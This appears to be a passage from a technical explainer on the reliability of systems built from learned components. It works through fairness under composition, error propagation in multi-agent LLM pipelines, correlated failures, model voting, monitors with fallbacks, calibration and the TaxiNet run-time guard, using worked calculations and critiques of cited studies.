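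Later researchers have returned to the case to find ways to catch such errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a measure called AEquity, which compares possible targets before a developer settles on one. It reports that the measure could identify the least biased target using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. An early check would therefore need relatively few patients, but someone still has to think of the better target and collect data on it.

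*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs the software should use. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and so sees a doctor less often. Adding home address to the inputs would help the software predict costs, its target, more accurately, but it would also lower that patient's score and make the software worse at identifying need.

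### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Even if every component has the right target and treats people fairly, the system may not. Dwork and Ilvento studied this problem mathematically. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose of a decision to have similar chances. If D(*u*, *v*) measures how different two people are and *p* is the probability of a favourable decision, then

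|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ D(*u*, *v*).

In Dwork and Ilvento's main example, advertisers compete for one space on a web page. Suppose a job advertiser treats two equally qualified people fairly, bidding for each with probability 0.5. A seller of household goods bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more likely to buy. If the seller always outbids the employer, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. They prove that for any rule for choosing between advertisers, there are some fair advertisers that will produce this kind of result. One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. Both people then have the same chance of seeing the job advertisement, but more spaces stay empty.

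Small disparities can also build up through a series of decisions. A hypothetical employer receives 8,000 applications from each of two groups. At each stage, 50% of the remaining candidates in group A pass, compared with 45% in group B, so the selection ratio of group B to group A is 0.9.

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B relative to A so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
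| CV screening | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 |
| Written test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.81 |
| Interview | 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |

Under the 80% rule, a US guideline for employers, no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Kusner and Loftus explain the rule in a commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint. Each stage here would meet the guideline with a ratio of 0.9, but the whole process would fail it with a ratio of 0.73.

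A later stage can reduce the gap. If the screening and the test were harder on group B, the candidates who got through may be stronger on average, and a good interviewer might pass 55% of them instead of 45%. The employer would then hire 891 people from group B, for an overall ratio of 0.89. An auditor who saw only the interviews would find that they favoured group B by a ratio of 1.1, even though the interviews made the whole process more equal. The interviews can't help good candidates whom the earlier stages rejected.

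When one success is enough, repeated decisions can widen a gap and then narrow it. Suppose one student has a 10% chance of admission at each college, another has a 20% chance, and the colleges decide independently. A student's chance of getting into at least one of *m* colleges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the chance at each college. With five applications, the two students have chances of 41% and 67%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 26. With 30 applications, it is about 4 points because both students are almost certain to get in somewhere.

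The order of decisions can matter too. If an employer with one vacancy considers candidates in turn and accepts each with probability 0.5 until someone fills it, the first candidate has a 0.5 probability of getting the job, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Dwork and Ilvento note that people with friends or family at a company often hear about vacancies first. Considering candidates in random order would remove that advantage.

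Fairness tests can be misleading. If job advertisements reach too few women, an employer may correct the overall imbalance by bidding more to reach women. But the extra advertisements may go only to women without young children, while sellers of household goods still outbid the employer for new mothers. Testing by gender would not reveal this, and the employer may be unable to test by parenthood because the law can prohibit collecting that data.

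### Shared models and retraining

The calculation for college admissions assumes that colleges make their mistakes independently. If they all buy the same software and give it the same information, their mistakes won't be independent. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in one group and 30% in another, and each applicant applies to five colleges. The table gives the probability that all five reject a qualified applicant.

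| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| One shared model | 20% | 30% |

The average number of wrongful rejections per person is the same in both rows (1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second). With a shared model, all the wrongful rejections fall on the same people, a form of common-cause failure that leaves them nowhere else to apply.

Different models can have a similar bias if they predict the same target. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, a professional body measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used health-risk tools by how well they predicted costs. A hospital that replaced its software with a competitor's might therefore have kept the same bias.

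Retraining can make a bias worse when a model's decisions determine what data the developer collects. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a disease. A hospital uses a model to decide whom to test, and it selects 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second. If selection within each group is unrelated to illness and the hospital records untested patients as healthy, its new data will show the disease in 16% of the first group and 8% of the second. A model retrained on those records will estimate that the second group has half the first group's risk, and may recommend even fewer tests for it. Testing a random sample of all patients would expose the mistake.

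Leaving out the untested patients avoids the false records, but some errors may persist. If the model overestimates a group's risk, the hospital tests many of its members, and retraining on the negative results corrects the estimate. But if the model underestimates the risk so badly that nobody in the group gets a test, there are no results to correct it, and the underestimate remains after retraining.

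Enrolment in the care programme could feed back into a patient's predicted costs for the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes raise spending on primary care and help at home, which could raise the predicted costs, but enrolment could also lower them by preventing an expensive emergency.

### Average risk or its distribution?

The risk sum adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. One argument for judging a system by this total is that an injury matters equally whoever is injured, so the best system causes the fewest injuries of a given severity. Another is that equalising error rates may make everyone worse off. A developer who compared the detectors in the table by how little their error rates differ between adults and children would prefer CSP to Faster R-CNN, although CSP misses far more people in both groups.

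That is a good objection to judging a system only by its disparities, but averages can mislead too. Suppose one driving system harms 2 in every million pedestrians it encounters, whatever their age, and another harms 1 in a million adults and 11 in a million children. If children make up 10% of encounters, both systems average 2 in a million. Near a school, where 60% of pedestrians might be children, the second system's average rises to 7 in a million. Even someone who cares only about total harm therefore needs separate figures for each group, because the total depends on where the system operates.

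The real disagreement begins when a fairer distribution costs additional injuries. Suppose the only alternative to the second system harms 2.5 in a million pedestrians of every age. Anyone who counts all injuries equally will keep the second system, with its average of 2. Someone who gives an injury to a child a weight of *w* will compare

0.9 × 1 + *w* × 0.1 × 11 with 0.9 × 2.5 + *w* × 0.1 × 2.5,

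and will prefer the alternative if *w* is greater than about 1.6. One could defend such a weight on the grounds that children lose more years of life, or that they gain little from the cars that endanger them. The risk calculation can include any weight, but it can't supply one.

Equal rates are not always fair either. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that standard fairness measures need care in medicine because patient populations and the costs of errors differ. Demographic parity, for example, would require a care programme to select the same share of Black and White patients. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 1.2, so equal selection rates would have given Black patients less help relative to their need. Equal miss rates for child and adult pedestrians would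 have a similar flaw if a missed child were more likely to die than a missed adult.

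## Several components: chains, redundancy and shared failures

Many systems contain more than one learned component. In a chain, which engineers call a series arrangement, each component works on the output of the one before, as when one language model writes a plan and another carries it out. In a redundant, or parallel, arrangement, several components do the same job and the system compares or combines their answers.

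### The product rule for a chain

If a chain of *n* steps succeeds only when every step succeeds, and step *i* goes wrong with probability ε*ᵢ*, then

P(success) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε*ₙ*).

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90.4% of the time and a chain of 100 steps only 36.6%. For the 100-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

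The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that nothing later in the chain corrects an error, and that every error ruins the result. Changing any of these assumptions can greatly change the answer.

When errors cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks fail than if errors were independent. Suppose half of all 100-step tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% at every step, and half are hard, with an error rate of 1.9%. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time. But 90.5% of the easy tasks and 14.7% of the hard ones succeed, for an average of 52.6%, compared with 36.6% if every step had an independent 1% error rate.

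Correction has a larger effect. If *p* is the probability that the work is correct after one step, *h* the probability that the next step spoils correct work and *r* the probability that it repairs wrong work, then

next *p* = *p* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

With *h* at 1% and *r* at 10%, the work is correct 90.9% of the time after 100 steps. Lowering *r* to 1% reduces this to 56.6%. If errors are never repaired but only one in ten matters, the chain succeeds 90.5% of the time.

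The product is also only as certain as its factors. Mezzi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by simulating a pipeline that repairs insecure software. A classifier flags vulnerable code, a second program tries to fix it, and the classifier then checks the result. The share of vulnerable code that the pipeline fixes is

system fix rate = recall × fixer's success rate,

because the fixer only works on code that the classifier has found. The researchers collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications on such classifiers. They ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, so a fixer that succeeds half the time could give a system fix rate anywhere from 3% to 50%.

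They applied the same range to AIBugHunter, a real pipeline whose developers had tested its two parts separately. Its classifier had a recall of 0.86 and its fixer a success rate of 0.44. Multiplying these gives 0.38 for the whole pipeline, while the simulation gave 0.03 to 0.47. The top of that range is slightly above 0.44, the most the formula allows, probably because of random variation in the simulation. The results vary so widely because the simulation covers every classifier in the literature. A team that had measured its own classifier on its own code could narrow the range considerably.

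The final check repairs nothing, so it isn't in the formula, but it affects what the developers believe. With a recall of 0.74, the average in the literature, the classifier flags 740 of 1,000 vulnerable samples and the fixer repairs 370. The check misses 96 of the 370 failed repairs. The developers see 466 samples that appear fixed, of which about one in five is still vulnerable, and 260 more that the classifier never flagged. By Mezzi and colleagues' formula, the number of missed vulnerabilities falls as recall rises, although they write that it rises. Only its ratio to the number missed by the first classifier rises.

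### Errors that later stages repair or enlarge

A later stage can mask an error, as the taxiway controller did when it turned left for both "right" and "far right". It can also make the error harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of language-model agents that writes financial reports. In its example, the first agent gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, and a third attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. A reviewer without the source documents then approves the report because it is consistent.

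Arithmetic can also enlarge an error. If that company had revenue of $80 billion (an invented figure), its gross profit would be $16.9 billion, but the report would show $8.8 billion. A 13% error in the cost would become a 48% error in the profit.

In some chains, later components also commonly repair earlier errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which a planner, an executor and a critic answered multiple-choice questions in turn. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer about 40% of the time when it went first. When a Claude Sonnet model and then Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it, using a structured format for handing over answers, 9% of the final answers were wrong. The product rule cannot account for this improvement, because it implies that a chain is never more accurate than its first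 step.

The later agents could correct so many errors because they also saw the question. An agent that receives only the previous agent's text, like the reviewer of the financial report, cannot start again from the original question. The chain did slightly worse than its best member, Gemini, which got only 7.6% of the questions wrong on its own.

Barrak reports that Claude as executor repaired 10.01% of answers and spoiled 0.25%. These appear to be shares of all its AGIEval answers, since 79 and 2 out of 789 give those percentages. However, *r* is the share of wrong answers repaired, and *h* is the share of correct answers spoiled. The planners' average error rates imply about 160 wrong answers, so *r* was about a half and *h* about 0.3%. These values are for one model in one position, and GPT-4o in the same position repaired 2.28% of answers and spoiled 1.33%.

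### When a better component makes the system worse

Improving a learned component does not always improve the whole chain, contrary to what the product rule implies, even when the developer retrains everything downstream. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call a change a self-defeating improvement when one component scores better on its own test but a component that uses its output scores worse on its own test after retraining.

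Their main example is a system that finds cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. A network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. The system converts this into distance with

distance = *C* / disparity,

where *C* depends on the cameras. If *C* is 400 (an invented value), an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and one 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel puts the near object 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres too far away.

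Wu and colleagues compared a network trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The second network had a lower average disparity error (1.21 against 1.28). It was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, where most of the cars were. When two car detectors were retrained on its output, the average precision of one fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and that of the other from 33.64 to 32.78.

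One pedestrian detector got worse for another reason. With the new disparity estimates, its average precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. Its training images had also included more distant pedestrians, whose shapes the new estimates made noisier. When the researchers trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new estimates raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

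A component can also become less useful when its errors start to overlap with another's. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and no two are wrong on the same input, so a majority vote is always right. If a developer replaces one with a classifier that is wrong on only 8% of inputs, but one of the remaining two is also wrong on each of those inputs, the vote is wrong 8% of the time. Wu and colleagues construct a similar case, and another in which two components' errors cancel out until one component improves.

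Testing changes one at a time can miss such interactions. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises its own procedures during use. Seven changes that were each safe alone reversed the balance between its two kinds of error when applied together. The detector then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds of revision did not restore the balance.

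### Predicting how far an error will spread

Workflows with branches and loops need a calculation that follows every path. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed one called REPA for groups of language-model agents. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for four kinds of error, including false facts and invented content.

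From these scores they fit two matrices for each agent:

change in input = *A* × (planted error and changes in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = *M* × change in input.

*A* describes how errors from different places combine in what the agent reads, and *M* describes how strongly the agent reacts. For a new question, the calculation starts with the measured size of the planted error and works through the agents in order. It unrolls a loop into separate steps, one for each time an agent runs.

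With one kind of error, this amounts to multiplying along each path and adding the results. Say an agent passes on half of an error to two others, which pass on 0.4 and 0.8 of what they receive to a final agent, which passes on half. If the two contributions simply add up in the final agent's input, the error in the answer is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3

of the original. Unlike the product rule, this calculation gives credit to agents that weaken an error.

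The predictions were much better at ranking susceptibility than at estimating its size. Across three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final answer directly from the planted error. But the average error in the predicted changes was only slightly smaller than the regression's, about 0.23 against 0.25. In a test of one of the models on ten subjects, REPA ranked conditions well for both DNA and photosynthesis, but its average error was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis.

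An engineer can therefore use REPA to decide which agent to examine first. When Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six workflows, accuracy fell from about 0.32 to 0.17. Restoring the one agent their diagnosis identified brought it back to about 0.31. An engineer can't use the susceptibility scores in a risk calculation, though, because they measure how much a text changes after someone plants an error, not how often errors arise or how often the final answer is wrong. The model that produced the scores behind the 0.84 had also received information about the planted errors and an instruction to ignore it, so that information may have affected the scores.

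### Checks between stages

If later agents make errors harder to recognise, checking the work early should help. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures in the output of the first agent in their financial pipeline. GPT-4o, working without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the false figures at that point and 50.9% in the final report. Part of this fall may reflect figures that the later agents left out. In a separate experiment without checks, 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report.

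In that experiment, 58.4% of the false figures survived when there was a single check at the end, compared with 16.2% when there was a check after every agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any.

The design can't support that conclusion. The end check could flag a false figure, but no agent was left to correct it, so the check could hardly change the result. The checks between agents passed on corrections. The experiment therefore compared correcting errors with only flagging them. A fair test of timing would have let the end check send the report back for correction. The checks also relied on reference values from the dataset. A company writing a new report would have to extract those values from its own documents, which would introduce some errors.

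The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of all 346 false figures. Only about a quarter of those figures were still in the text when the third check ran, so it flagged more than 40% of what remained. The paper nevertheless treats the 10.7% as evidence that an error is nearly impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative.

If the three checks failed independently, they would all miss 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, of the false figures. They actually missed 23.1%. The first check missed 85 figures, and the other two caught only five of those, so they added little protection. All three used the same rule for matching numbers, so they could all miss a figure in a format that the rule couldn't match.

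### Why separate components fail together

If two redundant components each fail on 1% of inputs, and the system fails only when both do, independence gives a system failure rate of 0.01², or one in 10,000. Any shared cause can raise this sharply. Dirt on a windscreen, for example, can blind two cameras at once. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, the joint failure rate is about

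0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108,

nearly eleven times the independent figure.

A shared source of information can cause a group of agents to fail together. When Yu and colleagues gave false information to every agent that read the task, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they gave it to only one agent. In one workflow where the agents exchanged messages freely, giving all of them false information reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%. Adding more agents that read the same source would not have removed the error from it.

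Components can fail together even if they have nothing in common except their task. Eckhardt and Lee gave the theory in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly built component fails on input *x*. Two teams that work separately produce components that both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

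E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both components fail if their failures are independent, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because a variance can't be negative, separately built components fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

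If half the inputs have a failure probability of 0.001 and the other half 0.019, the average is 0.01, but the joint failure probability is

(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.000181,

not 0.0001. When one component has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other fails with probability 1.81% instead of 1%. In the extreme case where 1% of inputs defeat every component and the rest defeat none, the joint failure rate is 1% and redundancy achieves nothing. Uneven difficulty thus hurts redundant components, although it helped the 100-step chain with the same error rates.

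The theory assumes that the teams' choices are unrelated. Teams that deliberately use different methods may struggle with different inputs and do better than the theory predicts, while models trained on much the same data may do worse.

Running one model several times is also a form of redundancy, and here it matters whether the model fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with

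consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks,

where *p* is the success rate on repeated runs of one task. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. One that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but with three runs and a majority vote on right or wrong, the consistent agent stays at 80% while the other reaches 89.6%. The consistent agent is easier to plan around, because its user can learn which tasks to keep away from it, but it gains nothing from repetition.

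### Three models and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a vote among three models is more reliable than the best of them alone. The models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list a substance's official hazard statements, for example that it is flammable. The vote keeps each statement that at least two models report. If one model leaves out one statement and another leaves out a different one, the vote still includes both.

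The calculation simplifies this by counting a failure whenever at least two models fail on the same substance. If the models fail independently with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability of that is

Φ = *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*.

The software that counts the votes can fail too, with probability *v*, so the whole system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*) × Φ.

However good the models are, this can never be lower than *v*.

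The researchers ran each model ten times on nine substances. The table gives the failures on the seven substances with more than one hazard statement. No model failed on the other two. The intervals cover a range of prior assumptions. They also depend on the assumptions that 80% of requests concern substances with more than one hazard statement and that the vote count fails once in 1,000 requests.

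| | Failed runs | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

The vote was much safer than the weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, because the other two can outvote it. At the upper ends of the intervals for substances with several statements, the failure probabilities are 0.0260 for GPT-5-mini and 0.1291 and 0.4369 for the other two, which gives the vote a failure probability Φ of 0.068. Most of that calculated risk comes from the 0.056 chance that Gemini and Qwen both fail. A designer who already has GPT-5-mini would add that risk by giving the other two a vote.

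To allow for shared failures, Tunctürk and colleagues assume that a fraction γ of the strongest model's failures come from a cause that makes all three models fail, and that each model's other failures are independent. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the upper end of the system's interval only from 0.0620 to 0.0723, because the strongest model has few failures to share. But this method leaves out causes that affect only Gemini and Qwen. If Qwen failed on every input on which Gemini failed, the chance of both failing would rise from 0.056 to 0.129.

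The vote count has more influence. If it failed on 5% of requests, the system's interval would be 0.0830 to 0.1080, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. The vote's one failure also came from how the system combined answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and Qwen left out a statement. The calculation did not cover that situation.

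Nine substances are too few to settle the comparison. The intervals in the table treat ten runs on one substance as ten separate pieces of evidence, although all seven of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. Counting each substance only once widened the interval to 0.0038–0.3351 for GPT-5-mini and 0.0484–0.4066 for the vote. The substances were also not a random sample. The study supports its method, and the practice of testing the vote count like any other component, better than it supports any ranking of these systems.

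### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The voting study is weak evidence on whether different models fail on the same inputs. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. If those substances were picked at random, the two models would have none in common four times in seven.

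Singh and Pawar provide better evidence, because they gave the same 346 false figures to four models and counted how many both models in each pair missed. The models saw the first agent's text but no source documents. The table compares these counts with the number expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the product of their individual miss counts divided by 346.

| Pair of models | Misses by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
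|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 168 and 95 | 46 | 73 |
| Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 | 168 and 84 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen3.5 | 168 and 45 | 22 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 | 95 and 84 | 23 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 | 95 and 45 | 12 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 | 84 and 45 | 11 | 25 |

Both models in every pair missed the same figures 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The models come from four companies, so buying from separate suppliers did not make their errors independent.

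The type of figure explains only a little of the overlap between Gemini's and Qwen's misses. Each model caught 48 of the 49 false percentages, which were often implausible, but fewer of the false dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could easily be 13% higher than they were. If the two models' misses were independent within each type, they would share about 14, still less than half of the 30 observed. Some dollar amounts may have been much harder to doubt than others, or the models may have learned from similar training data to treat the same figures as plausible. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

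A second model can still be worth having. Qwen alone missed 13.0% of the false figures. If DeepSeek also checked them and either model could raise an alarm, the pair would miss 7.2%, compared with 3.2% if their errors were independent. The pair would also raise more false alarms, but the study did not count those for these models. To find the joint miss rate for its own system, a team has to test both models on the same inputs and count how often both fail, because the rate can't be calculated from their separate accuracy scores.

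## Monitors, fallbacks and human checks

A monitor watches a component and can reject its output, as DeepSeek does when it checks figures that Qwen has passed. A monitor needs a fallback for the cases it rejects, such as taking another picture, stopping the car or asking a person. Monitors and fallbacks also make mistakes, so adding them can raise the system's risk as well as lower it. The simplest warning comes from the component itself, if it reports how unsure it is.

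### Passing on a probability

Suppose a pedestrian detector reports the probability *q* that someone is in the road, instead of only "pedestrian" or "clear road". Suppose also that driving on when there is a pedestrian causes 100 units of expected harm, and braking on a clear road causes 1. The expected harm is then 100 × *q* if the car drives on and 1 − *q* if it brakes.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Most likely label | Expected harm if the car drives on | Expected harm if it brakes | Better choice |
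|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Clear road | 0.20 | 1.00 | Drive on |
| 5% | Clear road | 5.00 | 0.95 | Brake |

The label is the same in both rows, so a controller that receives only the label has to treat them alike. If the controller is also given the probability, it can brake whenever *q* is above 1/101, or about 1%.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argued that driving software should pass probabilities through every stage, from perception to predicting what other road users will do to making a decision. This requires each stage to accept probabilities as well as produce them, and the paper noted that researchers had studied probabilistic inputs much less than outputs. In its example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path, and the perception network fails to notice that the other car is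 in the turning lane with its indicator flashing.

Some invented numbers show what the next stage loses if it gets only a label. Say the network gives a 30% probability that the other car is in the turning lane, and a car turns 90% of the time from that lane and 2% of the time from the other one. The probability that it turns is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284.

If perception passes on only the more likely lane, the prediction is 0.02, fourteen times too low, and nothing later in the chain can correct the error.

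The junction is an illustration, not an experiment. McAllister and colleagues proposed getting the probabilities from Bayesian deep learning, which considers many plausible settings of a network's parameters instead of one. An approximation that takes less computation is to run the network several times with random parts switched off, as Aich and colleagues later did to measure uncertainty in steering networks. McAllister and colleagues warned that such approximations can understate uncertainty, and said it was an open question how these inaccuracies build up along a chain.

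### Calibration

The braking rule works only if the reported probabilities match how often pedestrians are really there. A detector is calibrated if

P(pedestrian | reported probability = *q*) = *q*

for every value of *q*. Of all the images to which it gives a probability of 5%, for example, 5% should contain a pedestrian. If the detector reports 0.5% for those images instead, the car will drive on when it should brake.

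Calibration doesn't make a detector informative. If 1% of all images contain a pedestrian, a detector that reports 1% every time is perfectly calibrated and useless. It can also hold on average and fail in the conditions that matter. Suppose a detector reports 0.68% for a large set of images, 90% of them taken by day and 10% at night. If pedestrians appear in 0.2% of the day images and 5% of the night ones, the average is

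0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

so the detector is calibrated for the whole set. The car will still drive on at night, when the true probability is five times the level at which it should brake.

A threshold that worked on older data may need resetting when the setting changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software for reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the data had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold. If the software had already been in use, its errors in that period would have reached patients.

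### What a monitor adds and costs

A monitor makes a yes-or-no decision about each output. Let ε be the component's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the monitor rejects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that it rejects by mistake. If an error that gets through causes expected harm *h*, and each use of the fallback causes expected harm *k*, then

risk = ε × (1 − *d*) × *h* + (ε × *d* + (1 − ε) × *f*) × *k*.

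The first part is the risk from missed errors. The bracket in the second part is the share of outputs the monitor rejects, which is also the share of the time the system does not provide its normal service.

Take a component with a 1% error rate, where one error in ten causes harm. Without a monitor the risk is 0.001 per output. A monitor that catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs leaves a risk of 0.0001 from missed errors. It triggers the fallback 5.85% of the time, and in about 85% of those cases the component was right. The total then depends on how dangerous the fallback is:

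| Harm per use of the fallback | Risk from missed errors | Risk from the fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00010 | 0.00006 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00059 | 0.00069 |
| 2% | 0.00010 | 0.00117 | 0.00127 |

In the last row, the system is more dangerous with the monitor than without it, even though the monitor catches nine errors in ten. The monitor stops reducing overall risk when the fallback has about a 1.5% chance of causing harm each time it is used. Stopping is a mild fallback for a warehouse vehicle, but the risk from stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may well be higher than that. A more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms too, so the safest setting depends on the fallback as much as on the component.

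### The TaxiNet guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor, which they call a run-time guard, to their Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on 5,554 separate images and recorded the values of 160 neurons in the layers just before the output. A program then searched for combinations of values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. One of the resulting rules has eight conditions and matched 755 images, all of which TaxiNet had got wrong by at least one of these margins.

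When an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row it gives up and goes into a safe state. On the 11,108 test images, the guard accepted 9,125. Heading accuracy was 69.99% over all the images and 76% over the accepted ones, while position accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78%. The paper's counts for heading give the guard's own error rates:

| TaxiNet's heading category | Images | Accepted | Rejected |
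|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,775 | 6,935 | 840 (11%) |
| Wrong | 3,333 | 2,190 | 1,143 (34%) |
| All | 11,108 | 9,125 | 1,983 (18%) |

The guard lets through two-thirds of the wrong headings. Some of the 840 rejections in the first row may have been justified, because the network could have got the heading category right but the position wrong.

The risk falls by more than these figures suggest. If we repeat the earlier two-step calculation with the guard's figures, the probability that the aircraft exceeds its heading limit drops from 0.98% to 0.43%. The probability of the first mistaken right turn falls only slightly, from 26.6% to 23.7%. But the second usually requires the network to read a right heading as left, and the guard catches many of those errors, which occurred in 211 of 1,972 images without it and 76 of 1,596 with it. Păsăreanu and colleagues did the calculation for longer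 runs and also found lower probabilities of both leaving the taxiway and turning too far.

Their model makes the fallback seem to cause almost no disruption. If each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But the next image shows the same taxiway in the same light, so one rejection may make another more likely. If each rejection had a 90% chance of leading to another, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%, and the aircraft would keep stopping. The model holds the aircraft still while the camera takes new pictures, whereas a real one would keep rolling without guidance. It also gives every image the same chance of passing, although the guard accepted 95% of images with a left heading and only 79% of those with a straight one.

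### Monitors with the same blind spots

In the formula for a monitor, *d* is the share of the component's own errors that the monitor catches, which can be very different from the monitor's score on a separate test. Suppose the monitor in the invented example caught 90% of artificially blurred images in testing, but the errors on the road come from glare, which it recognises only 20% of the time. With a harm of 0.1% per use of the fallback, the risk is then 0.00085. The monitor cuts the risk by 15% instead of the expected 84%, and it still rejects one correct output in twenty.

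The TaxiNet guard is exposed to this problem because it reads the network's own neurons. If two images produce the same values in those neurons, the guard must treat them alike, even if the network is right about one and wrong about the other. A second network with its own camera would not have this limit, but the last section showed that separately built models also tend to fail on the same inputs. A fallback that uses a different kind of measurement is more likely to find what the first network missed.

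The ScreenTrustMRI trial measured the effect of such a fallback in breast screening. Software estimated the cancer risk of women whose mammograms had looked clear, and some of those with high scores then had an MRI scan, which uses magnetic fields instead of X-rays. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among high-scoring women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Since both groups had high scores, the comparison measures the value of the fallback, but not how many cancers the monitor missed among women with low scores.

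### Shields

A shield is a monitor that checks the controller's proposed action instead of the component's output, and blocks the action if it is too likely to be unsafe. Shielding is simple when the true state is known, because engineers can work out beforehand which actions are safe in each state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield for systems whose only information about the state comes from an unreliable network. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker can't see the true state.

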